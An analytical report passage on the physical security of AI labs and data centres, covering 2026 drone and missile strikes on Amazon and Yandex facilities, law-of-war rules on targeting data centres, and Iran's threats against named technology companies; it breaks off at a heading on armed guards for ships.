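Weak protection is dangerous too, because it leaves easy chances to steal or sabotage. An official who would never approve a missile strike might well approve a small, deniable attack on a cooling system. National security professionals described one possible sequence to Harris and Harris: China watches an American lab get close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab and finishes the work at home. Preventing the theft would break that sequence, but a government that can no longer steal a lab's work also has less reason to keep the lab running. This is a strong argument for protecting the power supply at the same time as the weights.

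Good defences could leave a frightened government with only violent options, a danger that matters more if states openly threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Even so, nearly everything a company would do up to SL3 seems unlikely to alarm a rival. Two-person approval and a spare transformer threaten nobody, and both would be worth having even if criminals were the only danger. A rival would have more reason for alarm at SL5, where a lab would work closely with the security agencies and outsiders couldn't see what it was doing. A lab that goes that far should keep publishing what its models can do and refuse to take part in operations against foreign labs.

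## Military strikes on data centres in 2026: Amazon in the Gulf, Yandex in Russia

A data centre that meets the highest of RAND's security levels could still burn down if an explosive drone hit its roof. In 2026 armed forces openly and repeatedly attacked commercial data centres. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf from March onwards, Russia bombed data centres in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine struck three of Yandex's data centres in October. Yandex is a Russian search engine company now heavily involved in AI.

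Attribution was much easier than it had been for Google or Sony, because the attackers were armed forces that usually announced what they had done. But this helped the companies little, because they still had no lawful way to retaliate.

### The first strikes on Amazon

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing drones and missiles at Israel and several Gulf states. The next day Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which have separate power, networks and cooling so that a failure in one does not disable the others. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE.

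In Bahrain, a drone came down near a third site and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, notes that Iran may have narrowly missed the site or been aiming at something else. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, the attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services. People in the UAE had trouble using banking and food-delivery apps.

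Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, though it is unclear how an attack would do that. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests broader aims, such as hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences.

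Nobody has publicly shown that any armed force used these sites. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but US rules generally require contractors to keep defence data inside the United States or on American bases. Sean Gorman, a contractor for the US Air Force, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, but that some contractors' data and non-operational data could have been at the damaged sites.

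### How Amazon responded

The fire brigade cut power to the first building, including its backup generators, while fighting the fire. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to a company notice quoted by 404 Media. Operators in a war zone should probably agree beforehand with the local fire brigade on how to decide when a restart is safe. Amazon moved traffic away from the damaged zone where it could, but webhosting.today (2026) reported that customers soon got errors from basic networking functions even outside that zone.

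Amazon said it was putting the safety of its staff first and working with the local authorities. It didn't say whether any employees had been injured.

Amazon's early public notices described power and connectivity problems, and then unidentified "objects" that had struck a data centre. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon confirmed the drone strikes late on 2 March. The company may have wanted to be sure first, but the delay could have harmed customers, who may wait for a power fault to end but are more likely to move their data at once if they hear about a drone strike. An operator can say that a building has serious physical damage before it knows who caused it.

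Amazon was more open after it confirmed the strikes. It warned that recovery would be "prolonged" and advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). From 4 March it sent updates to affected customers' private dashboards, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026). An advantage of using private dashboards may have been that Iran learned less about what it had hit.

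Advising customers to leave was probably the most useful thing Amazon did. In April a second availability zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline, but by then most customers had moved. Amazon also stopped charging for services in the affected areas, according to Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*.

### The July strikes and the lost data

A ceasefire ended on 8 July, and on 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) noted that nobody could independently verify this at the time. Bloomberg later confirmed damage at two sites from satellite images, which didn't show how severe it was. One of the sites was a data centre owned by the Bahraini telecoms company Batelco that housed some of Amazon's equipment,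 according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*. A local company can therefore become a target because it hosts another company's equipment.

On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to the notice quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon said it had tried every option to recover the data that customers in Bahrain hadn't moved. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the company was replacing equipment in the UAE and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

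The loss in Bahrain shows the limits of spreading copies of data across availability zones. This protects customers well against a fire or a broken cable, which would rarely affect several zones at once. But missiles can hit several zones in a small country, so a copy in another country protects against them far better than a copy in the next zone.

None of the public accounts describes any retaliation by Amazon, though governments were fighting a war. Bloomberg reported in March that the United States and Israel had attacked data centres in Tehran linked to the Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*.

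Amazon's restraint did not prevent further strikes, but it is hard to see what else the company could have done. According to Trend's *Iran's IRGC reports strike on U.S. company's data center in Bahrain*, the Guards said the missile attack of 21 July was a response to American air strikes on Iran's Darkhovin nuclear plant. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, reported a different reason, that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon could perhaps have given up its military contracts, but it had no control over American air strikes.

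### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Russia destroyed a Ukrainian government backup data centre in February 2022, but its campaign against commercial sites began in earnest in September 2026. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026) gives a chronology. On 23 September Russia hit sites run by New Telco and United DC, and about 100,000 households in Kyiv had internet problems. The next day it hit Parkovyi, which RTVI describes as Ukraine's largest data centre. On 25 September it hit the telecoms firm Datagroup and the hosting company Cosmonova, which said its data centre would not reopen.

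Russia said these sites served Ukraine's armed forces and that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup site. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that data centres were civilian infrastructure and carried warnings of incoming missiles and drones. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reported that a drone strike on one data centre in a central business district killed four people in the area. Russia's claim could be true of only some of the sites, and outsiders can't easily check it.

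### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

On 8 October Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centre at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down. The next day they partly disabled a second site, in the Kaluga region, and on 11 October a third attack stopped all work at a site in Vladimir. The regional governor reported nine people injured in the Kaluga attacks. Yandex reported no casualties at Vladimir, but the strikes there damaged electrical substations and cut power in parts of the city.

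The failures affected Yandex's voice assistant, cloud databases and access to its language model, as well as other companies' banking apps and shops, according to the Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. In *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026), Alexander Savitsky, who runs a dating app with 8,000 users, said none of them could get into it. His backup database was also in Yandex's cloud, and he couldn't restore it elsewhere. A backup with the same provider may be of no use when the whole provider is disrupted.

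Yandex was commendably blunt with its customers after the Vladimir strike. It said its remaining systems were unstable and told customers to use any other recovery plans they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). It also reached a deal with other cloud companies so that customers could move to them quickly. Yandex removed data centres from its online maps as well, but this was unlikely to prevent further strikes because the attacking air force had already located three of them.

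The damage to Russian AI is harder to judge. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to develop its AI model. *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet UA.NEWS, relays an investigation by the publication T-invariant, which found that the attacks had disabled all three. Yandex cooled its servers with outside air, which reportedly carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to six months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because of sanctions.

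The setback of years claimed in UA.NEWS's headline would follow only if Yandex had to replace many of the chips and couldn't get them, or other computing power, elsewhere. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026) that nobody really knew how much damage there was, but that it was presumably considerable because two of the sites were still offline.

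### Reprisal or economic target

There is strong evidence that Ukraine was retaliating against Russia. President Zelensky said "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" and called the Kaluga strike "our tit-for-tat response". An unnamed senior official told reporters that Ukraine wanted to show the Russians it could do the same to them.

Kyiv gave economic reasons for the attack as well as revenge. Vesti.bg's *Украински дронове парализираха „руския Google“* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that Ukraine wanted to hit infrastructure that earned money for Russia's war and to make Russia spend resources on repairs. Ukraine had already attacked the warehouses of large Russian online shops. Yandex would have been an attractive target for that campaign even if Russia had left Kyiv's data centres alone, though the timing suggests the Russian strikes led Ukraine to attack sooner.

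The reasons matter because the law of war restricts reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that both Russia and Ukraine have joined, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would therefore need to justify each strike by what the data centre did for Russia's military, not by what Russia had done in Kyiv. It is doubtful that a data centre's earnings for the Russian state would justify a strike. The United States accepts some attacks on industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, but most other governments and legal scholars want a closer link to the fighting.

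There is little sign yet that the strikes deterred Russia, if that was their purpose. Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities continued that weekend. Ukraine later hit a data centre in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Mint (2026) describes the data centre as still under construction.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which an armed force may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. According to the analysis in Just Security, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

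Whether a data centre is a military objective depends mainly on what the building does now or will do in future. It can become one if it stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI. Storing files on civilian park rangers wouldn't be enough, even if an army employed the rangers. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon doesn't make every Amazon building a military objective, because the building itself has to contribute to military action.

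Just Security argues that a data centre doesn't become a target merely because someone trained a model there that the military later used. The site would have to be helping the military now, for instance by running or updating the model, or be intended for such work. An AI lab that sells to a defence ministry therefore has good reason to know which data centres it uses for the ministry's work.

Under the prevailing view, an attacker that doubts whether an object is military must treat it as civilian. The attacker must also find out what the object is before it fires. Iran said that it struck Amazon's sites to identify their role. If it meant this literally, it came close to admitting a violation.

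Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the March strikes likely war crimes. Just Security concludes that they were unlawful if the sites had no current or nearly certain future military use, but that if the sites did have such a use, there isn't enough public information for a definite judgement. This more cautious position is better supported, because Iran may have had intelligence that it didn't publish. Still, Iran has the weaker case, because there is no public evidence of military use and its official reason for the strikes suggests doubt.

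### A bank and an air force in one building

If a data centre runs payments for a bank and also helps an air force choose targets, most lawyers would treat the whole building as a military objective, even if the air force used only a few racks. The attacker still has to respect proportionality, which in the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This test doesn't compare the attack with harm the attacker has already suffered, so a strike identical to the enemy's can still be disproportionate.

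Governments disagree about whether damage to the bank's own servers counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat everything in an indivisible military objective as part of the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count damage to the civilian parts as civilian harm.

| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the bank's servers | Doesn't count | Counts |
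| Death of civilian engineers in the building | Counts | Counts |
| Fire in a block of flats next door | Counts | Counts |
| Customers can't see their balance for a day | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Patients die because the site also ran a hospital's systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |

The other side of the comparison is the military advantage. Destroying a data centre may gain the attacker very little if the air force keeps copies of its data in three other buildings, but the gain could be large if the site holds the only processors that can run the targeting software. Because commercial clouds keep spare copies, an attack on any one building can be harder to justify.

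The attacker must also take feasible precautions. In the ICRC's view, it might have to disable the air force's access with a cyber operation instead of bombing, or hit only the hall with the military servers. But fire usually spreads beyond one hall, as it did at Amazon's site in the UAE. An attacker also usually knows little about who rents which racks, so it may honestly fail to foresee that a hospital depends on them. Attackers legally have to weigh only the harm they could foresee, so the rule protects civilians less than it seems to.

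### When staff lose their protection

An engineer who works in a lawful target is still a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC interprets this as an act that is likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people, causes the harm directly, and is done in support of the other side. Replacing a faulty disk or restoring the bank's database would not qualify, but operating the targeting software during an air raid probably would.

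An engineer who is protected from direct attack can still die in a strike on the data centre. That possible death counts in the proportionality assessment, but the attacker may decide that the military advantage outweighs it. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also warns that Iran or Russia is unlikely to care about the distinction between industry and combatants.

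Companies should therefore plan for the physical danger, whatever their employees' legal status. When Russia destroyed a data centre used by the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost, the company's staff were sheltering elsewhere. At Cosmonova, a second strike followed the first, and the company said all its employees were safe. Operators should assume that a second drone may follow the first, and should keep repair crews away until the authorities say the danger has passed. They might lose some servers that a quick repair could have saved, but the crews' safety matters more.

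### Keeping military work apart

Warring states have a duty to take feasible steps to protect civilians on their territory from attacks. According to Just Security, a government can apply this duty to data centres by running its own military sites, putting military servers in separate buildings at a commercial provider, or at least keeping military work off the systems that hospitals and banks need. South Korea has a separate military data centre, and when North Korean hackers attacked it, civilian data and services were unaffected.

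Separation has drawbacks. Military customers want commercial clouds for processors and software that a government may not have. Israel has made this argument, and a small country might be unable to afford a comparable system of its own. A provider that reserves a building for one customer also can't use the idle machines there for others. A separate site is a clearer target too, so it should be well away from homes.

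The duty falls on states, but SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that data centre operators and the companies that lease from them should also take precautions so that data centres don't become lawful targets. A company can refuse to put military work in a building shared with civilian customers, or require that separation in its contracts. It can also stop serving a military customer. In autumn 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from its cloud after reports that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls there.

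Keeping military work out of a data centre protects civilian customers, such as a bank, only if the enemy knows about the separation and cares. The US military already keeps most of its sensitive data out of commercial sites in the Gulf, and Iran struck Amazon's buildings anyway. A company could publicly certify that a site does no military work and allow a neutral inspector to check. But if it certified four of its five sites, everyone would know that the fifth did the military work. The company would also have to keep its promise during a war, when its own government might demand the space.

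Even so, separation is worth paying for where the company can manage it. It deprives the attacker of its best legal argument and makes it easier for other governments to condemn a strike. It also helps against attackers who try to obey the law, though the Iranian and Russian strikes suggest that a company shouldn't rely on them doing so.

### What an operator may do about drones

Stokel-Walker (2026), writing in Scientific American, describes several defences that don't involve weapons. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect approaching drones, which may give staff time to reach a shelter. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, suggests building screens around generators and ventilation equipment. Operators can also hang nets or screens to make the site harder to observe from the air.

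These measures are cheap compared with the equipment they protect, and some would help against debris or a near miss like the one in Bahrain. They might not stop a direct hit from a large drone. Soot got into Yandex's servers, so another precaution is to make sure staff can quickly close the air intakes and safely shut down the machines during a nearby fire.

Aviation rules usually forbid jamming a drone's signals or shooting it down without official permission. A jammer can interfere with the navigation or communications of other aircraft, and a damaged drone may fall on a house. A security guard also can't reliably tell an enemy drone from a police drone or a neighbour's toy drone. Jamming may not work anyway, since some newer drones don't transmit control signals.

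Even with permission, a private operator that fired at enemy drones in wartime would take on a serious legal risk. If its data centre were a lawful military objective, guards who defended it this way might be taking a direct part in hostilities and could lose their protection from attack. The operator would usually do better to ask the government for air defence, but an air-defence battery is itself a military target, and a badly placed one would draw fire towards the building.

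Underground sites may offer better protection. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, the UAE is considering them, along with drone defences near data centres. Oleksandr Olshansky, MiroHost's president, told Stokel-Walker that proper protection might mean building deep underground, but he thought this unrealistic. He also said no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone.

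### Spare capacity abroad

Before a Russian strike destroyed its data centre on 23 September, MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian systems. The strike affected only about one customer in 20. By comparison, Yandex's customers lost dozens of services when drones hit three sites in four days.

The comparison is a little unfair to Yandex, which is far larger and lost more buildings. Yandex also had fewer options for storing copies abroad, because Russia has strict rules on keeping data at home, while Ukrainian providers can keep copies in the European Union. Such rules can make a country's data easier to destroy, so governments that fear an attack should consider allowing encrypted copies in a friendly country.

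The preparations that protected MiroHost were expensive. Olshansky said the company had roughly doubled its computing capacity in case of an attack. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, said that cloud providers let customers spread their work across distant regions, but that many customers don't because of the cost and complexity. Those who lost their data in Bahrain may have decided against it for the same reasons, which would have seemed reasonable before 2026.

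Insurance can cover only part of the loss. Goldman reported that premiums for data centres were rising sharply and that some insurers weren't comfortable with certain risks. A company may instead build somewhere else. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity of a huge data centre complex in the UAE, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease. The war may be one reason for the delay, though deals of that size are often slow.

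Spare capacity is harder for an AI developer to arrange than for a web host. A lab can cheaply keep a second copy of its model weights abroad, and may be able to rent enough processors there to keep serving customers. But a second training cluster could cost billions of dollars, which would be difficult to justify as a precaution. A lab that lost its only large cluster might therefore keep its current model running but have to stop work on the next one.

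## Iran's threats against named technology companies and their staff, spring 2026

Iran also threatened companies and sites that it had not hit. A month after its drones first damaged Amazon's data centres, it named 18 companies as targets, and three days later it threatened a large AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. Iran tied its threats to what the United States and Israel did, so the companies could not meet its conditions.

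### The list of 31 March

US and Israeli attacks had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. On 31 March 2026 the Guards accused American technology and AI companies of helping to find the victims, and declared the companies legitimate targets. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) lists the 18 companies they named. Sixteen are American: Apple, Boeing, Cisco, Dell, GE, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, JPMorgan, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and Tesla. The other two are G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the Abu Dhabi project, and Spire Solutions, a cybersecurity firm in Dubai.

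The threat took effect at 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April. The Free Press Journal's *Intel Responds To Iran Threat To US Tech Firms* reported that attacks would begin that day, but the Guards' wording was narrower. Ada Derana's *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026), which carried CNN's text, reported that from that hour the companies should expect to lose facilities "in return for each assassination in Iran". The deadline therefore marked when the Guards would start holding further killings against the companies, rather than a date by which the companies had to meet a demand.

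The Guards also told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces at once, and people living within a kilometre of the companies' sites to move away. That radius covers about three square kilometres, which in central Dubai or Tel Aviv would include many people who have nothing to do with technology. Under the law of war, such a warning doesn't make an office a lawful target, and neighbours who stay at home remain civilians.

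The list was a poor guide to which companies were in danger, and being left off it did not mean a company was safe. Iran had already hit Amazon's data centres, yet Amazon was not on the list. ABP Live's *Iran Warns Of Attack On US Tech Firms* reported that the Guards also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of helping with drone operations and the choice of targets but listed neither company, although they did list a carmaker and a bank.

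### The Stargate video

In a video released on 3 April, Iranian Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with "complete and utter annihilation". The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that he would carry out the threat if the United States bombed Iranian power stations and desalination plants, as President Trump had threatened to do. It was the first time Iran had named a particular site in this way.

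The video opened on what looked like empty desert in Google Maps, then switched to a simulated night view of the campus. Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'* attributed the video to the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, a senior Iranian military command, while other outlets attributed it to the Guards. The difference hardly matters for a company, since both are part of the Iranian state.

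Iran was right about the location, which had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted. Because Iran knew the location, keeping it secret no longer protected anyone. Iran could have found it without a spy in the project, since satellites can photograph a building site of several square kilometres.

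A ceasefire came into force on 7 April, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Grozi nam „największy kryzys stulecia”*. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* confirms that the threatened strike on Stargate did not occur. This is only weak evidence that Iran was bluffing. The day before the ceasefire, Trump was still only threatening the power stations, so the condition for the strike had apparently not been met. Iran may also have doubted that its drones would get through, or never have intended to use them.

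Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) warned two days into the ceasefire that Iran's targets remained active. The July strikes in Bahrain showed that the warning was sound.

Iranian officials have kept making similar threats. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told Press TV that another attack on Iran would put American data centres and AI sites across the region at risk (*If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). On 27 November, the Greek news site iefimerida reported that an Iranian news agency had published an AI-generated video of the offices of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX exploding. Speaking to CNN three days later, Rezaei repeated his threat, this time about data centres still under construction.

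IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* noted that Rezaei named no site and did not say anyone had ordered an attack. His condition, that Trump restart the war, was also vague. WSVN's *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’* reported that American forces were still occasionally hitting Iranian targets, in strikes that Washington called limited or defensive. A company can't tell which of these strikes, if any, Iran would treat as restarting the war.

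### What the companies said and did

Intel was the first company on the list to respond publicly. It said its team's safety was its "number one priority" and that it was taking steps to protect workers and facilities in the Middle East, but it did not describe those steps. Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan gave no statement when reporters asked, according to Quartz. Three days after the Stargate video, OpenAI had not publicly commented on it.

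Some companies may have moved staff to safety without telling reporters, but there is little evidence of how many did. Quartz reported that, before the list came out, some American companies had asked employees in the Gulf to work remotely, but it didn't name them. IBTimes UK relayed reports that several companies were reviewing their security. Neither account shows that any particular company evacuated an office because of the list.

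The changes to the Abu Dhabi campus are better documented, though mostly through unnamed sources. Six sources told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. Four said that the project, originally planned as a single campus of 26 square kilometres, would now probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were also considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military files. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster, would go ahead at the original site with some extra protection.

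G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details for security. OpenAI reported "good progress". Neither statement confirms or rules out a redesign. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, also partners in the project, did not reply.

Iran's strikes are a likelier cause of the UAE's change of plans than the video, because Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states, several weeks before the video appeared. The video may have added some urgency. The threats did not drive investors out. In June, speakers at a technology forum said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf, according to *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026). People with money in the region have an interest in saying so, but nobody who spoke to Reuters in September described a cancellation.

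### Why neither a counter-threat nor a concession fits

Iran was trying to influence the US and Israeli governments by threatening companies they might care about. In effect it treated the companies as hostages, so they probably couldn't end the threats by negotiating with Iran themselves.

A counter-threat would have been useless and perhaps dangerous. Oracle has no lawful way to hurt the Revolutionary Guards, who have been under sanctions for years. If an executive had threatened retaliation for an attack, Iranian officials might have taken this as a message from the US government, since they already regarded the companies as part of its war effort.

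A concession also fails, but because the companies can't meet Iran's conditions. The hackers who attacked Sony wanted it to withdraw a film, which it could do. Apple can't stop an Israeli air strike, and Nvidia can't promise that American bombers will spare a power station. Even a company that gave up all its business in the Gulf would not have satisfied either condition.

The Guards came closest to making an offer when they said in their statement that companies which "actively participate in terrorist designs" would face action for each killing. This could be read generously as implying that a company could avoid attack by ending such work, but the Guards didn't say which work they meant, how they would check that it had ended, or whether they would then take the company off the list. Three days later, a completely different condition appeared in the Stargate video. A company that had made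 a concession on 1 April would have had no reason to think it had gained anything by doing so.

### Protecting staff and saying little

The companies could still protect their people, and had a duty to. Employers in most countries owe their staff reasonable care, and after a public threat that specifies a time and a radius, a company can hardly claim it didn't foresee the danger. The duty should cover everyone who works in the building, including cleaners, guards and contractors as well as engineers.

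Remote work is a good start, but it doesn't help everyone. An engineer who lives 500 metres from the office is still inside the circle the Guards described, and staff in Apple's Dubai shops can't work from home. Tom's Hardware reported that 13 percent of Nvidia's workforce was in Israel, where Intel had 9,355 employees. Most of them presumably have homes and families there and may need a shelter and paid leave more than a flight out.

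A company also can't close its offices every time an Iranian official makes a threat, because Iran could then shut down much of the region's technology industry with threats alone. It can use the conditions in the threats to decide when to close. After 1 April, a company could have kept its offices open with few staff and sent everybody home as soon as news broke that another Iranian leader had been killed, without waiting for a further warning. It could have cleared the Stargate building site as soon as an Iranian power station was bombed. This would have failed if Iran had struck without its condition being met, so the building would still have needed shelters.

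Host governments are the best channel for private contact. They run the air defences, and their diplomats can talk to Iran and pass on facts, such as that a building is an ordinary sales office. The United States has listed the Guards as a terrorist organisation since 2019, so an American company that negotiated with them directly would risk prosecution, especially if it paid them. The UAE is an awkward messenger for G42 because the UAE's national security adviser controls the company. Pakistan, where American and Iranian negotiators met, might be more convincing. It is unknown whether any company tried this, as would be expected if the contact was discreet.

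False claims need a quick answer. Iran said on 2 April that it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Dubai's media office denied it the same day. The denial was useful, but the government promotes Dubai as a safe place for business and so has a reason to deny attacks. Four days later, The Next Web still described the claim as disputed. Oracle could have helped by telling customers whether its service was running, which they could check for themselves. Photographs of an undamaged building would have been more persuasive, but could also have helped Iran aim better.

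Otherwise, the less a threatened company says in public, the better. Intel's statement is a good model because it was aimed at employees and their families and gave Iran nothing to answer. It didn't mention the war, dispute the accusation about assassinations or reveal where anyone worked. OpenAI's public silence was also defensible if the company was talking to the people on the building site.

### Military contracts and the price of giving in

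The Guards said they had chosen their targets because the companies helped kill Iranians. The claim had some basis for some of the companies. bne IntelliNews wrote that Palantir, a data analytics company, was widely reported to be supplying targeting and battlefield analysis in the war. Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East* noted reports that the United States had used Anthropic's AI in its first air strikes.

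Critics argue that military contracts make a company a target. An enemy has an obvious reason to disable a system that helps to find its commanders, and Simanjuntak, writing for the Asia Society, points to ample precedent for attacks on civilian infrastructure suspected of serving military operations. The people at risk often didn't choose the contract. A receptionist in Dubai, for example, may never have heard of the deal that executives signed in California, and gets none of the profit from it.

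Defenders answer that a company which drops a contract under threat rewards the threat. If a video were enough to make suppliers leave the US military, other governments would make similar videos. Defenders can add that leaving might not protect the company. Iran fired more than 3,000 drones and missiles at Gulf states in about the first month of the war, according to CSIS figures cited by Quartz, and it clearly didn't aim only at military contractors.

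A company that cancels a military contract the week after a threat will look as if it gave in, even if it had been planning to cancel for months. But refusing to change anything after a threat would be just as foolish, because Iran's threat would then keep the company in a contract it had come to regret. Companies should decide before a crisis which military work they are willing to do and what protection their staff will need, then review the decision afterwards on the same grounds. A company that thinks the work is wrong should give it up for that reason, and one that thinks it is right should expect to pay for the extra security.

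A company shouldn't delay moving people out of danger for fear of appearing weak. Iran gains very little from an empty office, and the company can keep the contract while its staff work somewhere safer.

### Attackers with no known link to a state

On 6 April, three days after the Stargate video, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "no data centers". Days later, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then tried to force his way into the company's headquarters, saying he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside.

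The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a brief from a New York research organisation that studies political violence, mentions no link between these attacks and any state. It traces the Texan's path from an interest in AI safety to a belief that AI threatened human existence, and then to praise for martyrdom. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and the group distanced itself from the attack. Gibson had supported a data centre in a residential part of his city. An anxious security team might still have connected the attacks with Iran, because they came within about a week of a public threat to OpenAI's largest foreign project and the Texan was carrying a manifesto listing purported addresses of AI executives and investors.

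The Soufan Center found that online hostility to AI mostly concerned jobs, wealth, electricity bills and officials who wouldn't listen. Only a small but growing number of comments were violent, and the most common threat was to sabotage data centres. The center also cited researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's prediction that as executives improve their security, attackers will turn to less protected people, such as local officials. If he is right, a lab that protects only its chief executive may shift the danger to other staff, such as site managers.

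A threat assessment is a structured judgement of how likely somebody is to carry out violence and what would make it less likely. It can begin before anyone knows who the person works for, because most of what it asks can be answered from the threat itself and from what the person has done:

| | List of 18 companies | Stargate video | Attack on Altman's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind it | The Revolutionary Guards, openly | Iran's military, openly | A 20-year-old from Texas, with no known link to a state |
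| Stated condition | Further killings of Iranian leaders | American bombing of power and desalination plants | None reported |
| Sign of ability | Earlier strikes on Amazon | Those strikes, and the correct location | He came to the house with a petrol bomb |
| Most urgent protection | Fewer people in Gulf offices | A plan to clear the building site | Guards at homes and entrances, and the police |

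Suppose that on 4 April an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco had received an anonymous email that quoted the video and gave her home address. The sender could have been an Iranian agent, an admirer of Iran, an American who hated data centres or a bored teenager. The address would have been the most worrying part, whoever sent it. The company should have kept the email and its technical data, called the police and the FBI, and offered her somewhere else to stay that night. It should have recorded that the sender quoted an Iranian video, without calling the email an Iranian threat.

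Wrongly attributing a threat to Iran may lead police to look for a foreign agent and pay too little attention to an angry neighbour. It may also bring Iranian-born colleagues under suspicion for no reason. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* reports that after Rezaei's threat in November, some Americans suggested online that Iran should attack their local data centres instead. Such a post may be a joke, or may justify a visit from the police, but it is not evidence that the person who wrote it works for Iran.

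The company shouldn't rule out a state too early either. CBS News' *Iran has "increased efforts to target U.S. personnel," intel chief warns* reported a memo in which Jay Clayton said that Iranian plots had "reached advanced stages". "U.S. personnel" usually means officials and troops, so the memo may not apply to engineers. The FBI is much better placed to determine whether a state is involved, and the company can help by giving it the email and the facts without a theory about who is responsible.

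## Armed guards on merchant ships: written rules for private force

The technology companies that Iran threatened had to leave armed defence to the Gulf governments. After about 2008, pirates off Somalia were seizing ships and holding crews for ransom across an area too large for navies to cover, so many shipping companies hired armed guards. The written rules for those guards are the best documented example of companies using physical force in graduated steps.

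### How the guards came aboard

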